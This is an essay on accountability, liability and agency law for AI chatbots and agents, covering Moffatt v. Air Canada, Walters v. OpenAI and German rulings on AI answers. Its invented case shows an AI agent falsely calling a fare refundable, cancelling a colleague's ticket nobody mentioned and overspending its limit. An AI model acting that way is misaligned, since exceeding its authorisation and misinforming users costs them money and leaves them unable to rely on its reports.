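# Accountability for AI systems that act: authorisation, answerability and repair

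## How people hold one another to account, and what changes when software acts

Accountability is a relationship in which one person or organisation must explain and justify conduct to another, who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. A club's treasurer is accountable to its members in this way, as a minister is to parliament. Two related practices are giving the treasurer the right to spend the money in the first place and putting matters right if the money is lost or misused. These practices developed among people and the organisations they run. AI agents are programs, built on an AI model, that pursue a goal by taking steps through tools, accounts or other computer systems. They now spend money, send messages and alter records for their users, and it is an open question how much of the older practice applies to them.

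### The actor and the forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Today people mostly use the word for authorities answering to citizens, rather than subjects answering to a king. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on European government, opens with this history. Writers on AI have since borrowed the article's definition of accountability. Bovens drew on Day and Klein's 1987 study of five public services. According to the catalogue entry in Statewatch's *Accountabilities*, Day and Klein argued that elections do not necessarily make anyone accountable and that real accountability needs dialogue about how to evaluate performance.

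Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole agency, and the forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor first tells the forum what happened, with reasons if something went wrong. The forum then questions the actor, and can challenge the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, before it passes judgement. The actor must be under a formal or informal obligation throughout, so a press release that a company issues voluntarily does not count.

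Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible. This possibility distinguishes being called to account from a voluntary conversation. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get results without the power to punish, and because a forum may also approve of what it finds.

The definition is deliberately narrow. Publishing information is not enough for accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Control is broader than accountability, since it includes ways of directing people's conduct without asking anyone to justify it, such as a manager's order or a locked door. The distinction matters for software because it is much easier to restrict what a system can do than to build a process in which someone must justify what it did.

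### What "responsible" can mean

A forum that asks who is responsible may mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses: causal responsibility, role responsibility, legal liability and moral responsibility. It includes legal duties in role responsibility. Separating duty from liability is useful because a person can breach a duty of care but harm nobody and owe nothing. Answerability, the duty to explain oneself to somebody entitled to ask, needs to be listed separately from these four senses.

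Suppose that a technician at a clinic unplugs a freezer to charge a phone, and a batch of vaccine spoils.

| Sense | What it means | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The actor was a cause of the event, though perhaps not the only or the main one | The technician pulled the plug |
| Role responsibility | Tasks or duties come with the actor's position | The head pharmacist's job includes checking the freezer every evening |
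| Moral responsibility | The actor caused the event, could have done otherwise and could have foreseen the result; blame also requires falling short of a duty or a standard of care | The technician read the warning label and pulled the plug anyway |
| Legal duty | The law requires certain conduct | The clinic must take reasonable care of its patients |
| Liability | The law makes the actor pay or suffer a penalty | The clinic owes compensation to a patient whom a spoiled dose harmed, because the technician's employer is liable for the technician's negligence |
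| Answerability | The actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum | The head pharmacist must explain the loss to an inspector, even though she made her evening check |

These senses of responsibility are related but distinct. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but sufficient for neither. People still infer blame from causation. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. Liability also doesn't always require fault. An employer pays for an employee's negligence, and under strict product liability a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect without having been careless.

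Whether answerability can also exist without fault is more contested. The philosopher David Shoemaker argues that a person is answerable for a harm only if reviewing how she deliberated could help her prevent similar outcomes, so nobody is answerable for a harm that nobody could have foreseen. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) replies that the overseer of an AI system can be answerable for a harm she had no chance to catch, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions against harms of that type. This seems right for the pharmacist, but it applies only if the role really gave the person that earlier chance. One of the tests Porter and colleagues set for a fair role is that the person can actually perform it, and they say that a driver who must take over an automated car instantaneously has a role that fails this test.

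Very little of the table applies to an AI system. It can cause harm and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can have no duties, moral responsibility or liability, because no legal system treats it as a legal person and it is not a moral agent, since it cannot choose not to act as it does. The legal reason describes current law, while the moral reason rests on a philosophical claim about choice. The dominant view is that AI systems are not moral agents, though other philosophers base it on sentience, consciousness or understanding. Either way, questions of blame and payment pass to people and organisations. There is a further dispute about whether some harms then leave nobody who can fairly take the blame (the alleged "responsibility gap").

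Software does not fit easily into the actor's role. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that Bovens's framework and its main rivals were made for people and organisations. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, keeps a human or corporate "responsible party" who answers the forum's questions about the AI. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want the program itself to give accounts, demand them from other programs and change its behaviour afterwards. They expect a rationally designed program to put more effort into goals for which it may face a sanction. Their approach could work for explanation and learning, but not for compensation, which needs a party with money and a legal duty to pay it, so it looks like a supplement to Kun's.

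### Before the account and after it

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, ask what must already be in place for a forum to hold anyone to account at all. They name three conditions:

- **Recognised authority.** The principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf the actor acts, grants the actor authority to serve its interests, and the actor recognises that the forum may demand an account. Without this, reporting is a favour.
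- **Interrogation.** The actor is open to scrutiny from outside. Somebody accountable only to himself is not accountable.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor what the actor does with the delegated task and evaluate the results, so that the actor cannot use the power arbitrarily.

The first condition presupposes an earlier step, delegation, which Novelli and colleagues say logically comes before accountability. In Bovens's description, voters delegate to representatives, representatives to ministers and ministers to civil servants, and each gives an account to the one above it in the chain. Authorisation is the grant, by someone entitled to give it, of the right to do a certain kind of act. The law of agency determines when such a grant binds the person who gave it. The forum needs to know what was authorised to judge what was done. For example, an auditor who does not know what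 the members let the treasurer spend can find out where the money went, but not whether the treasurer did wrong.

When authority is granted badly, the person who acts on it cannot properly account for her actions later. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a hypothetical but plausible case in which a public employee ranks job candidates with rating software. Her managers press her to use it for every post, give her little time and train her badly, so she does not know that it is unsuited to some of the posts. When asked for her reasons, she gives them truthfully, but no reasonable listener should accept them, because she does not understand the tool she relied on. Blaming her would not supply the missing explanation. A candidate she turned down may be entitled to an explanation from her department,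 but not from her managers, whose choices caused most of the harm.

For simplicity, Novelli and colleagues treat the principal and the forum as the same party, while noting that they can differ. The difference matters when an act harms a third party who neither ordered it nor runs the system. That person delegated nothing but still has a reason to demand both an account and repair.

Bovens's definition of accountability allows for repair, which includes correction, reversal, compensation, apology and prevention of a repeat, but does not require it. He counts civil remedies among the possible consequences, mentions ombudsmen who secure redress, and writes that a public reckoning can open the way to "penitence, reparation and forgiveness". But if a regulator questions, condemns and fines a company, and the fine goes to the treasury, every element of accountability is present and the customer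 who lost money has still not been repaid. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* makes the same criticism of schemes that rely on reputation scores for AI agents, because a damaged reputation is no remedy to the person harmed, and of schemes that rely on prevention, because no preventive system catches everything.

Kun gives the historical example of clause 61 of Magna Carta, which set up a forum of twenty-five barons in 1215. If the king or his officials offended against anyone, four of the barons were to declare the offence to him and claim immediate redress before resorting to military force. Kun's own model of accountable AI starts with delegating a task, moves through questions, debate and judgement, and ends with a sanction and then updates to the AI. These updates protect later users but provide no redress to a user who has already been harmed. Cranefield and Oren handle this better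 by including remedies for the harmed party among the outcomes of the process.

They also offer a fictional scenario that shows how trouble in one practice can lead to trouble in another. A human operator oversees robots bringing relief after an earthquake. A supply robot arrives hours late, and wounded people get worse. When questioned, the robot reports that it had met an obstacle that wasn't on its map. A rule let it request a new aerial map only if the current one was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator sends a drone with supplies, cuts the threshold to one hour and postpones maintenance on the mapping drones so they can fly more often. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. A supervisor then calls the operator to account and finds that she had not consulted a maintenance technician.

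If the robot had reported only the obstacle, the operator would have sent the supplies and left the faulty rule in force. The quality of the repair therefore depends on how complete the account is. The repair she did order also included a new authorisation, to fly more and service less, which nobody had checked. Cranefield and Oren add that an actor has to decide during the task what information to keep. If whoever authorises the task does not require a record, the forum may later have nothing to question.

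### Informing and acting

Some AI systems only provide information, and a person must act on it before anything changes. For example, a program may suggest a drug dose, but a nurse decides whether to give it. Other systems act by changing a record, a payment or a message themselves. Loi and Spielkamp similarly distinguish between delegating cognitive tasks and delegating executive ones.

Whether a system informs or acts affects who can give an account. When a system informs, a person decides what to do with its output, and a forum can question that person. When a system acts, the last human decision may have come much earlier, in an instruction, a setting or the choice to deploy the system. Systems that only inform can still do harm. Loi and Spielkamp suggest that a program which only calculates risk scores for criminal justice may deserve more attention than one which translates foreign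 company news with no human involved.

An AI agent is built around a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text from the fragments before it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains that the model becomes an agent when it can emit text in a prescribed format that names an action, called a tool. Surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which selects the next step, and the cycle repeats. Credentials, such as a password or an access token, give the tools access to somebody's account. The trace is the stored record of the messages, tool calls and results. An AI agent is always software, unlike an agent in law, who is a person acting for another.

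A growing share of the tools downloaded for AI agents let the agents take actions. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools written for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other systems. Stein sorted them into perception tools (which read data), reasoning tools (which analyse it) and action tools (which modify something outside the agent). Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, though Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools they downloaded. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the figure is a much better guide to programming than to fields such as medicine or travel. Most of the action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are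 growing fast.

Many systems now both make statements and change things, partly because most real tasks require it. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists what such tasks involve: gathering information from several sources, tracking progress, choosing among tools and carrying out a series of actions. An agent has to read a calendar before it can change it, and it usually tells its user what it found and did. Stein traces the rise in action tools to general-purpose ones, such as browser control. An agent uses the same browser tool to read a page and click a button. A single run can therefore produce both statements and changes, and a false statement can lead the user to agree to a change or the agent itself to take the wrong action.

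The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that AI systems could already make purchases, send emails and run code. After a harm, it said, investigators need to establish which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. It described the technical means for establishing this as being at an early stage. These include verifiable digital identities for agents, explicit permissions that users set and auditable logs of what agents do.

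### An invented example: Ana's flight

In this invented case, Ana holds a $600 airline ticket. She tells her AI agent to move her flight to Friday for at most $200 extra. The agent wrongly tells her that the old fare is refundable. It cancels her ticket and that of her colleague Ben, whom she had not mentioned. It buys Ana a new ticket for $850. Ben must pay $750 for a replacement.

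## Answering for what a system says

Ana's trouble began when her agent told her, falsely, that the old fare was refundable. If a clerk at a travel agency had asserted this instead, he would have vouched for it. Ana could have asked him how he knew, and he should have been able to point to the fare rules. If he discovered his mistake, he should have corrected it before she acted on it. Philosophers in the tradition of C. S. Peirce and Robert Brandom define assertion by such commitments, so that a person who asserts something takes responsibility for its truth. The clerk could have taken less responsibility by telling her that he thought the fare was refundable but that she should check.

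### Negligent misstatement

The law turns part of this practice into a claim for money. Someone who suffers a loss by relying on another person's careless statement can sue for negligent misstatement, or negligent misrepresentation as Canadian courts call it. The claimant must prove four things:

1. The speaker owed the listener a duty of care. A surveyor owes one to the client who pays for the survey, but normally not to a stranger who overhears him on a train.
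2. The statement was false or misleading, and the speaker made it carelessly. A surveyor who misses a defect that no competent surveyor would have found is wrong without being careless.
3. The listener relied on the statement, and it was reasonable to do so.
4. The reliance caused a loss.

The court then tries to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement.

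### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known application of these rules to a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline ruled out claims after travel.

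Moffatt paid 794.98 Canadian dollars for the flight out and 845.38 for the flight back, applied for the reduction on 17 November, and didn't get it. In February 2023, after Moffatt had sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The update was meant to correct the error for later customers, but Moffatt still had not been reimbursed. The airline says it offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

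Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It never explained this argument. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said it amounted to a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Retellings of the case often attribute that claim to the airline itself. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, and it invoked the terms of its tariff. Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

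Rivers found that an airline owes its customer a duty of care and that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot. He found this reliance reasonable because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. His finding of carelessness had much less support. Air Canada had given no information about how its chatbot worked, and Rivers inferred a lack of reasonable care from little more than the wrong answer and the airline's poor excuses for it. He rejected the defence based on the tariff because the airline had not produced the relevant terms.

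He awarded $650.88 in damages, which with interest and fees came to $812.02. (The decision's own figures actually give damages of $670.88. Two arithmetical slips of $10 each went against Moffatt.)

This tribunal's rulings apply only to the parties before it, as International Business Times' *AI Safety for Business* points out. On a mailing list for law academics, Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, and Low, replying under the same title, asked whether the missing contract terms would have held up against a consumer. It is also unclear whether the case concerned generative AI, since the chat took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Still, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) groups it with a German ruling of May 2026 and finds early signs that judges will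 treat a chatbot's statements like any other content on a company's site.

### Whose statement is it?

Rivers did not need to decide whether a chatbot can assert anything. That question is harder for generated text, because no person wrote it and often nobody at the company reads it.

On one view, a sentence produced by a language model is nobody's testimony. A thermometer gives information without vouching for it, and whoever reads it has to judge how reliable it is. A language model, on this view, is a much more complicated instrument of the same sort, with no reputation to protect and nothing to lose by being wrong. It can give reasons when a user asks for them and apologise when the user objects, as a human speaker would be expected to, but the apology usually changes nothing outside that conversation, and the next user may get the same false answer. This is a good reason to deny that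 the program asserts anything, at least if assertion means taking on a commitment.

Someone may still be committed to what a system says. On the rival view, the words are a statement by the deployer, meaning whoever puts the system to use. The German ruling is an example. Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that told an enquirer the company's directors, "Dr Rick" and "Dr Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors, but neither is a specialist. A consumer association sued for an injunction. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously, with no human decision behind its answers, and that the company had supplied it only with accurate material.

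The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own conduct because, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains, the company was responsible for the tool and had enough influence over it. Aesthetify had demonstrated that influence when, after the complaint, it had the chatbot changed so that it stopped giving those answers. The human decision that mattered was putting this chatbot on this website. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

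This second view seems right for companies like Air Canada and Aesthetify. Organisations have long taken responsibility for price lists that no director has read, and an airline knows its own fare rules far better than its customers do. The view is less obviously right for a search engine or a general-purpose chatbot, which produces answers about almost any person or subject that depend partly on how the user phrases the question.

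### False statements about other people

Those systems cause a different kind of harm, to the person the statement describes, who has not relied on it and may never have seen it. The usual claim is defamation, which means roughly that someone damaged the claimant's reputation by communicating a false statement to others.

In January 2026 a Google search for the name of a German publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete function suggested, returned an AI Overview, the generated summary above the list of links. It began with "Yes" and went on to accuse the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps. The system had mixed up the publisher with other companies. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held in May that the overview was Google's own statement. German law normally makes a search engine act on unlawful content behind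 its links only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The court refused to extend this protection to the overview, for several reasons:

- The overview had its own wording and structure, and it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
- Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with its sources.
- People can use the internet without overviews, whereas they can't sensibly use it without search engines.
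- The publisher could not have sued the owners of the linked pages, because they had never made the claim. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, less obvious falsehoods would leave the victim without adequate protection from anyone.

The court issued an injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It did not award damages, and this kind of claim doesn't require proof of fault. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

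*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) regards the Munich judgment as part of a convergence among German courts, along with the Hamm ruling, a Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle and a Hamburg decision on a chatbot's fabrication. "Convergence" is too strong, because four days after the Munich judgment a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other people's pages. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) favours the Berlin approach, partly because operators who are liable for every answer might suppress too much. The two rulings don't directly conflict, since the Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition. The Berlin reasoning also works only if the output is a summary of its sources, which the output in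 the Munich case was not.

There is a similar dispute in American law about section 230, which protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provides. *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), from the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that the statute would not protect an AI company, because the company's own program composes the false accusation. It also makes much the same point as the Munich court, that immunity for AI output would leave victims no one to sue, whereas an ordinary section 230 case at least has an original author. Even without immunity, a claimant must still win under ordinary defamation law, and the claimant in the first American case to be decided lost, largely because of a warning.

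### What a warning changes

A speaker can decline to vouch for a statement. In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the 1963 case in which the House of Lords recognised claims for negligent misstatement, a bank gave a favourable report on a customer's finances, and an advertising agency lost money by relying on it. The agency lost the case because the bank had given the report "without responsibility", which the agency knew when it relied on the report.

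OpenAI benefited from similar reasoning in Walters v. OpenAI. The journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes three independent grounds for the ruling. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that OpenAI warned users about errors and that Riehl admitted he had not believed the summary. Another was that OpenAI had not been negligent. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court relied on an expert's testimony that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. This is a fairly weak standard,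 since the best company in an industry can still be careless.

Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes a brief in which Walters objected that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who starts every rumour by admitting that it may be untrue. The comparison has some force, because the person whom the rumour hurts never agreed to the gossip's terms, and a warning on every answer doesn't help readers find the false one. But the case was unusually easy for OpenAI because Riehl was a sceptical journalist working on a story about a document that existed independently of ChatGPT.

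Google tried a version of the same defence in Munich, arguing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people are generally liable for a false statement even if others could disprove it with more research. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. This last point seems decisive for many AI products, because a company that promotes its answers as a way to save time can't reasonably blame readers for not checking them.

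Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI falsely attributed sexual assaults and a criminal record to him. In July 2026 a Delaware court let his case proceed, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports. Judge Meghan Adams would not rule on Google's warnings without evidence of which users saw which warning. She distinguished Walters because the Georgia court decided it after the parties had gathered evidence, and she noted that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

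The evidence that anyone had read the statements came partly from the system itself. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI reported giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google answered that this output was unreliable. Adams accepted the allegation for now because a claim in Delaware only has to be conceivable at this stage, so she has not found Google liable.

Taken together, these cases suggest that a warning can fairly shift the risk to a listener who sees it before acting and can check the answer at a reasonable cost. A notice behind a menu doesn't do this, and neither does one that the product's own design encourages people to ignore. For a person whom the statement defames, a warning matters only indirectly, through its effect on what readers believe. (Contract terms that shift losses to business customers work differently, because the customer has agreed to them.)

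### Why a false output is hard to take back

A false claim is harder to correct in a language model than in a newspaper. A newspaper can find the false sentence, print a correction and reach many of the same readers. A language model has no such sentence to find, because it produces each answer from the user's question, any web pages the system fetches, and its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The same false claim can appear in different words for different questions, and the company may not know who has read it.

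The operator can filter the output, add an instruction, change which pages the system fetches or train the model further, but each method has drawbacks. Aesthetify added an instruction to answer neutrally about specialist titles and a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The chatbot stopped making the false claim. However, the company had also advertised, apparently truthfully, that some of its current or former doctors were specialists, and the filter would presumably block that too. Further training can change unrelated answers, and it is hard to prove that it has removed a false association.

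The same difficulty arises under European data-protection law, which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about ChatGPT on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth it kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about the person but could not correct the date alone. In March 2025 noyb complained again on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web and the story no longer appeared, but noyb objected that the false data might remain in the model. Both are complaints rather than findings. A task force of European data-protection authorities did conclude in May 2024 that warning users about errors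 is not enough to satisfy the duty of accuracy.

Some of the difficulty is not technical. The publishers in the Munich case sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but according to the publishers, a search on 10 February still returned a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, so Google's system could produce a better answer.

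Both the Munich court and The Volokh Conspiracy give weight to what a company does after someone reports a specific falsehood. This is probably the most workable standard for general-purpose systems, since a company can't check every answer in advance but can check one that someone has reported. It does little about harm done before the report. A Minnesota solar company is suing Google over false AI-generated claims, and its founder says customers who have seen such claims are nearly impossible to win back, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

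### Ana's refund

If a technology company supplies Ana's agent and the airline's own website stated the fare rules correctly, Ana's case differs from Moffatt's because the airline told her nothing false. If anyone vouched for the refund, it was the company that supplies and controls the agent. Ana might be the one who has to answer if the agent sent the airline a false statement about her, because the airline would have good reason to treat that statement as hers.

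Ana's claim for negligent misstatement depends on whether she relied on what the agent said. If she read that the fare was refundable and told the agent to go ahead, she relied on the statement, as Moffatt did. People who approve an act because of the system's own summary are in the same position. If the agent instead made the error and cancelled the ticket in a single run, without waiting for her, she did not rely on the statement. She has lost the same $600, but her claim fails on its third element. A warning to check the answer would not have helped her, because she had no time to check, and a correction would not bring the ticket back.

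Ben's position is simpler because nobody told him anything. To hold someone to account for his cancelled ticket, he has to complain about the cancellation itself and ask who, if anyone, had authorised the agent to make it.

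## Authority under the law of agency

A lawyer trying to find out whether anyone authorised the cancellation of Ben's ticket would start with the law of agency, which determines when one person's act binds another. For example, a department store's buyer is a legal agent and the store is her principal, so the store has to pay for the coats she orders in its name. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) examines how far these rules fit AI agents that shop and book for people. Riedl and Desai find that computer science has a counterpart to the rules about how much a legal agent may do, but has neglected loyalty and the position of third parties.

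### An agreement that software cannot make

Agency begins with mutual assent. Riedl and Desai take their definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the case law. Under this definition, the principal shows that she agrees to someone acting on her behalf and subject to her control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. The agreement can be very informal. A friend can agree to act as an agent just by taking a shopping list and some cash and setting off for the shop.

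Ana did her half of this when she gave her instruction, but her AI agent could not do the other half. It may well have agreed to help, but software cannot take on a legal obligation. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties when they misbehave, and software agents can't. The Restatement's commentary takes the strict view that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, only an instrument of the person who uses it.

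Perhaps the company that supplies the AI agent could provide the missing consent. A company can agree to act for a customer, as a travel agency does, and use the software to do the job. Ana would then have a legal agent with duties and assets. But a company can sell her a tool without agreeing to represent her, and whether it has agreed depends on its contract and on how it described the service.

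The airline needs an answer in any case, to know whether it can resell Ana's old seat. If an AI agent's acts bound nobody because there was no agency relationship, doing business with one would be foolish. Riedl and Desai similarly argue that third parties would stop dealing with human agents if principals could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones.

### Software as an instrument

The simplest solution is to deny that Ana had a representative and say that she cancelled the ticket herself, using a program, just as she might have by clicking a button.

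American contract law has taken roughly this view for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing it. This is not an agent in the sense of agency law. Two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions. According to the Act's official comment, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, nobody can defeat a contract merely because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the program's action is "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

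The instrument view has the advantage of requiring nothing of the software, and it stops users from blaming their programs for bargains they regret. It also describes the automation of the 1990s well. If an office manager sets a program to reorder paper whenever fewer than ten boxes remain, she has chosen both the event and the response, so it is reasonable to call the order hers. Ana, by contrast, chose only a day and a price limit, and the AI agent decided to cancel. The drafters of the 1999 act foresaw something like this when they commented that programs might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly.

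Writers on AI governance haven't settled the question either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed articles and found that some authors treat these systems as goal-pursuing tools and others as agents of a principal.

The difference matters in practice when a program does something absurd. Suppose that Ana asks her AI agent for one ticket and it orders four hundred. If a human assistant had done this, the airline could hold Ana to the order only if it reasonably believed that the assistant had her authority. The claim that whatever a user's tool does is the user's own act includes no such limit, so lawyers would have to take one from elsewhere, such as the rules on contractual mistakes that the other side should have noticed. Agency law already has much more detailed limits. It is probably most sensible to accept that an AI agent is legally an instrument,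 and to use agency doctrines to decide how far other people may rely on what it does. Riedl and Desai think that courts may well draw on these doctrines.

### What Ana authorised

Actual authority is the authority a principal has given her legal agent, judged by what the agent could reasonably understand from her words and conduct. It includes express authority, which she has stated, and implied authority, which covers whatever the legal agent reasonably understands the task to require. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a legal agent must send a document by overnight mail for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. The post office would charge $75 and a courier $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, choosing the courier is reasonable and so probably within the legal agent's authority. Spending $150 is outside that authority, and the legal agent would have to pay the extra $50.

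Ana expressly instructed the AI agent to move her flight to Friday for at most $200 extra. By implication, she also allowed it to compare flights and pick a seat. Cancelling the old ticket and buying a new one could have been a reasonable way to move the flight if the extra cost had stayed within her limit. But the $600 ticket was not refundable, so the Friday flight cost her an extra $850, which was $650 over the limit. The AI agent mistakenly treated the ticket as refundable, but even with a refund Ana would have paid $250 extra. The agent therefore lacked actual authority for the exchange.

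If Ana read about the refund and told the AI agent to go ahead, she expressly authorised the cancellation, though on false information. Her approval would not have covered an $850 ticket unless she had also seen the price.

Implied authority carries over to AI agents fairly well, because software developers, like principals, cannot list in advance everything that an agent should and shouldn't do. Developers train language models to fill the gaps in an instruction in the way that the user would want. Riedl and Desai mention an AI agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. An instruction to buy groceries implies buying them at the best price, but that is of limited help if an outbreak of bird flu has made all eggs expensive, and the reasonable thing then is to ask the user. A court could apply the legal standard without inquiring into the program's understanding, by asking what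 a reasonable person with the same instruction would have taken it to allow. The sanction does not carry over, because an AI agent cannot owe Ana the $650 that a human agent who overspent would owe her.

### What the airline may rely on

The airline never saw Ana's instruction, and apparent authority protects third parties in this position. If a principal's own words or conduct lead someone reasonably to believe that her legal agent has authority, she must honour the deal even if she had privately forbidden it. For example, a company that gives an employee the title of vice-president of operations and a matching business card may have to honour a large contract that the employee had no permission to sign. The rule puts the risk on the principal because she controls the appearances. The legal agent cannot create apparent authority by himself, so a stranger cannot bind a company by printing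 his own business cards.

Ana gave the AI agent access to her airline account. The airline then received a cancellation and an order from that account. Neither was unusual, since people do give up cheap tickets and buy expensive ones. The airline may rely on both, at least for Ana's own ticket. Her $200 limit makes no difference if the airline had no way of knowing about it. The answer might change if the AI agent had told the airline about the limit, or had cancelled and rebooked forty times in an hour.

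This doctrine needs the least adjustment because it depends on how the principal behaved and what the third party could reasonably believe, not on the agent's state of mind. The instrument view gives the same result for Ana's ticket, but the two approaches can give different results in other cases. Suppose the AI agent tells the airline in a chat that Ana has authorised it to spend any amount. Under the agency rule this claim has no effect because it did not come from Ana, whereas on the instrument view Ana made the claim herself, through her program. The agency rule looks fairer here, since AI agents sometimes make things up and the airline should know this as well as Ana does.

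Two related rules work poorly for AI agents because they depend on the agent having money. Under the first, a human agent implicitly promises third parties that she has the authority she claims, and must compensate them if she doesn't. Under the second, a third party can hold an agent personally to a deal if she conceals that she is acting for somebody else. Both rules spare third parties from having to check what authority an agent has and whom she represents. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no customer to pursue and can at best try to find out who developed the bot. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to disclose what they are and whom they represent.

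They are not very worried about ordinary online shopping, because sellers require a card before shipping and the bank can often reverse a purchase that went beyond what the buyer wanted. The $850 may therefore be recoverable. But a bank cannot reverse the cancellation of a ticket, because the cancellation is not a payment.

### Approval after the fact

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The act then counts as authorised from the start. She must know the important facts when she approves, and must accept the whole transaction or none of it. Knowingly keeping the benefit can be enough to ratify the act, even if she says nothing.

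If Ana sees the $850 charge and flies on Friday anyway, she has probably ratified the purchase, and she can't keep the seat while disputing the price. If she objects as soon as she sees the charge, she hasn't ratified it. If the AI agent tells her only that her Friday flight is booked, and she flies before she learns what it cost, a court should not treat her taking the flight as approval.

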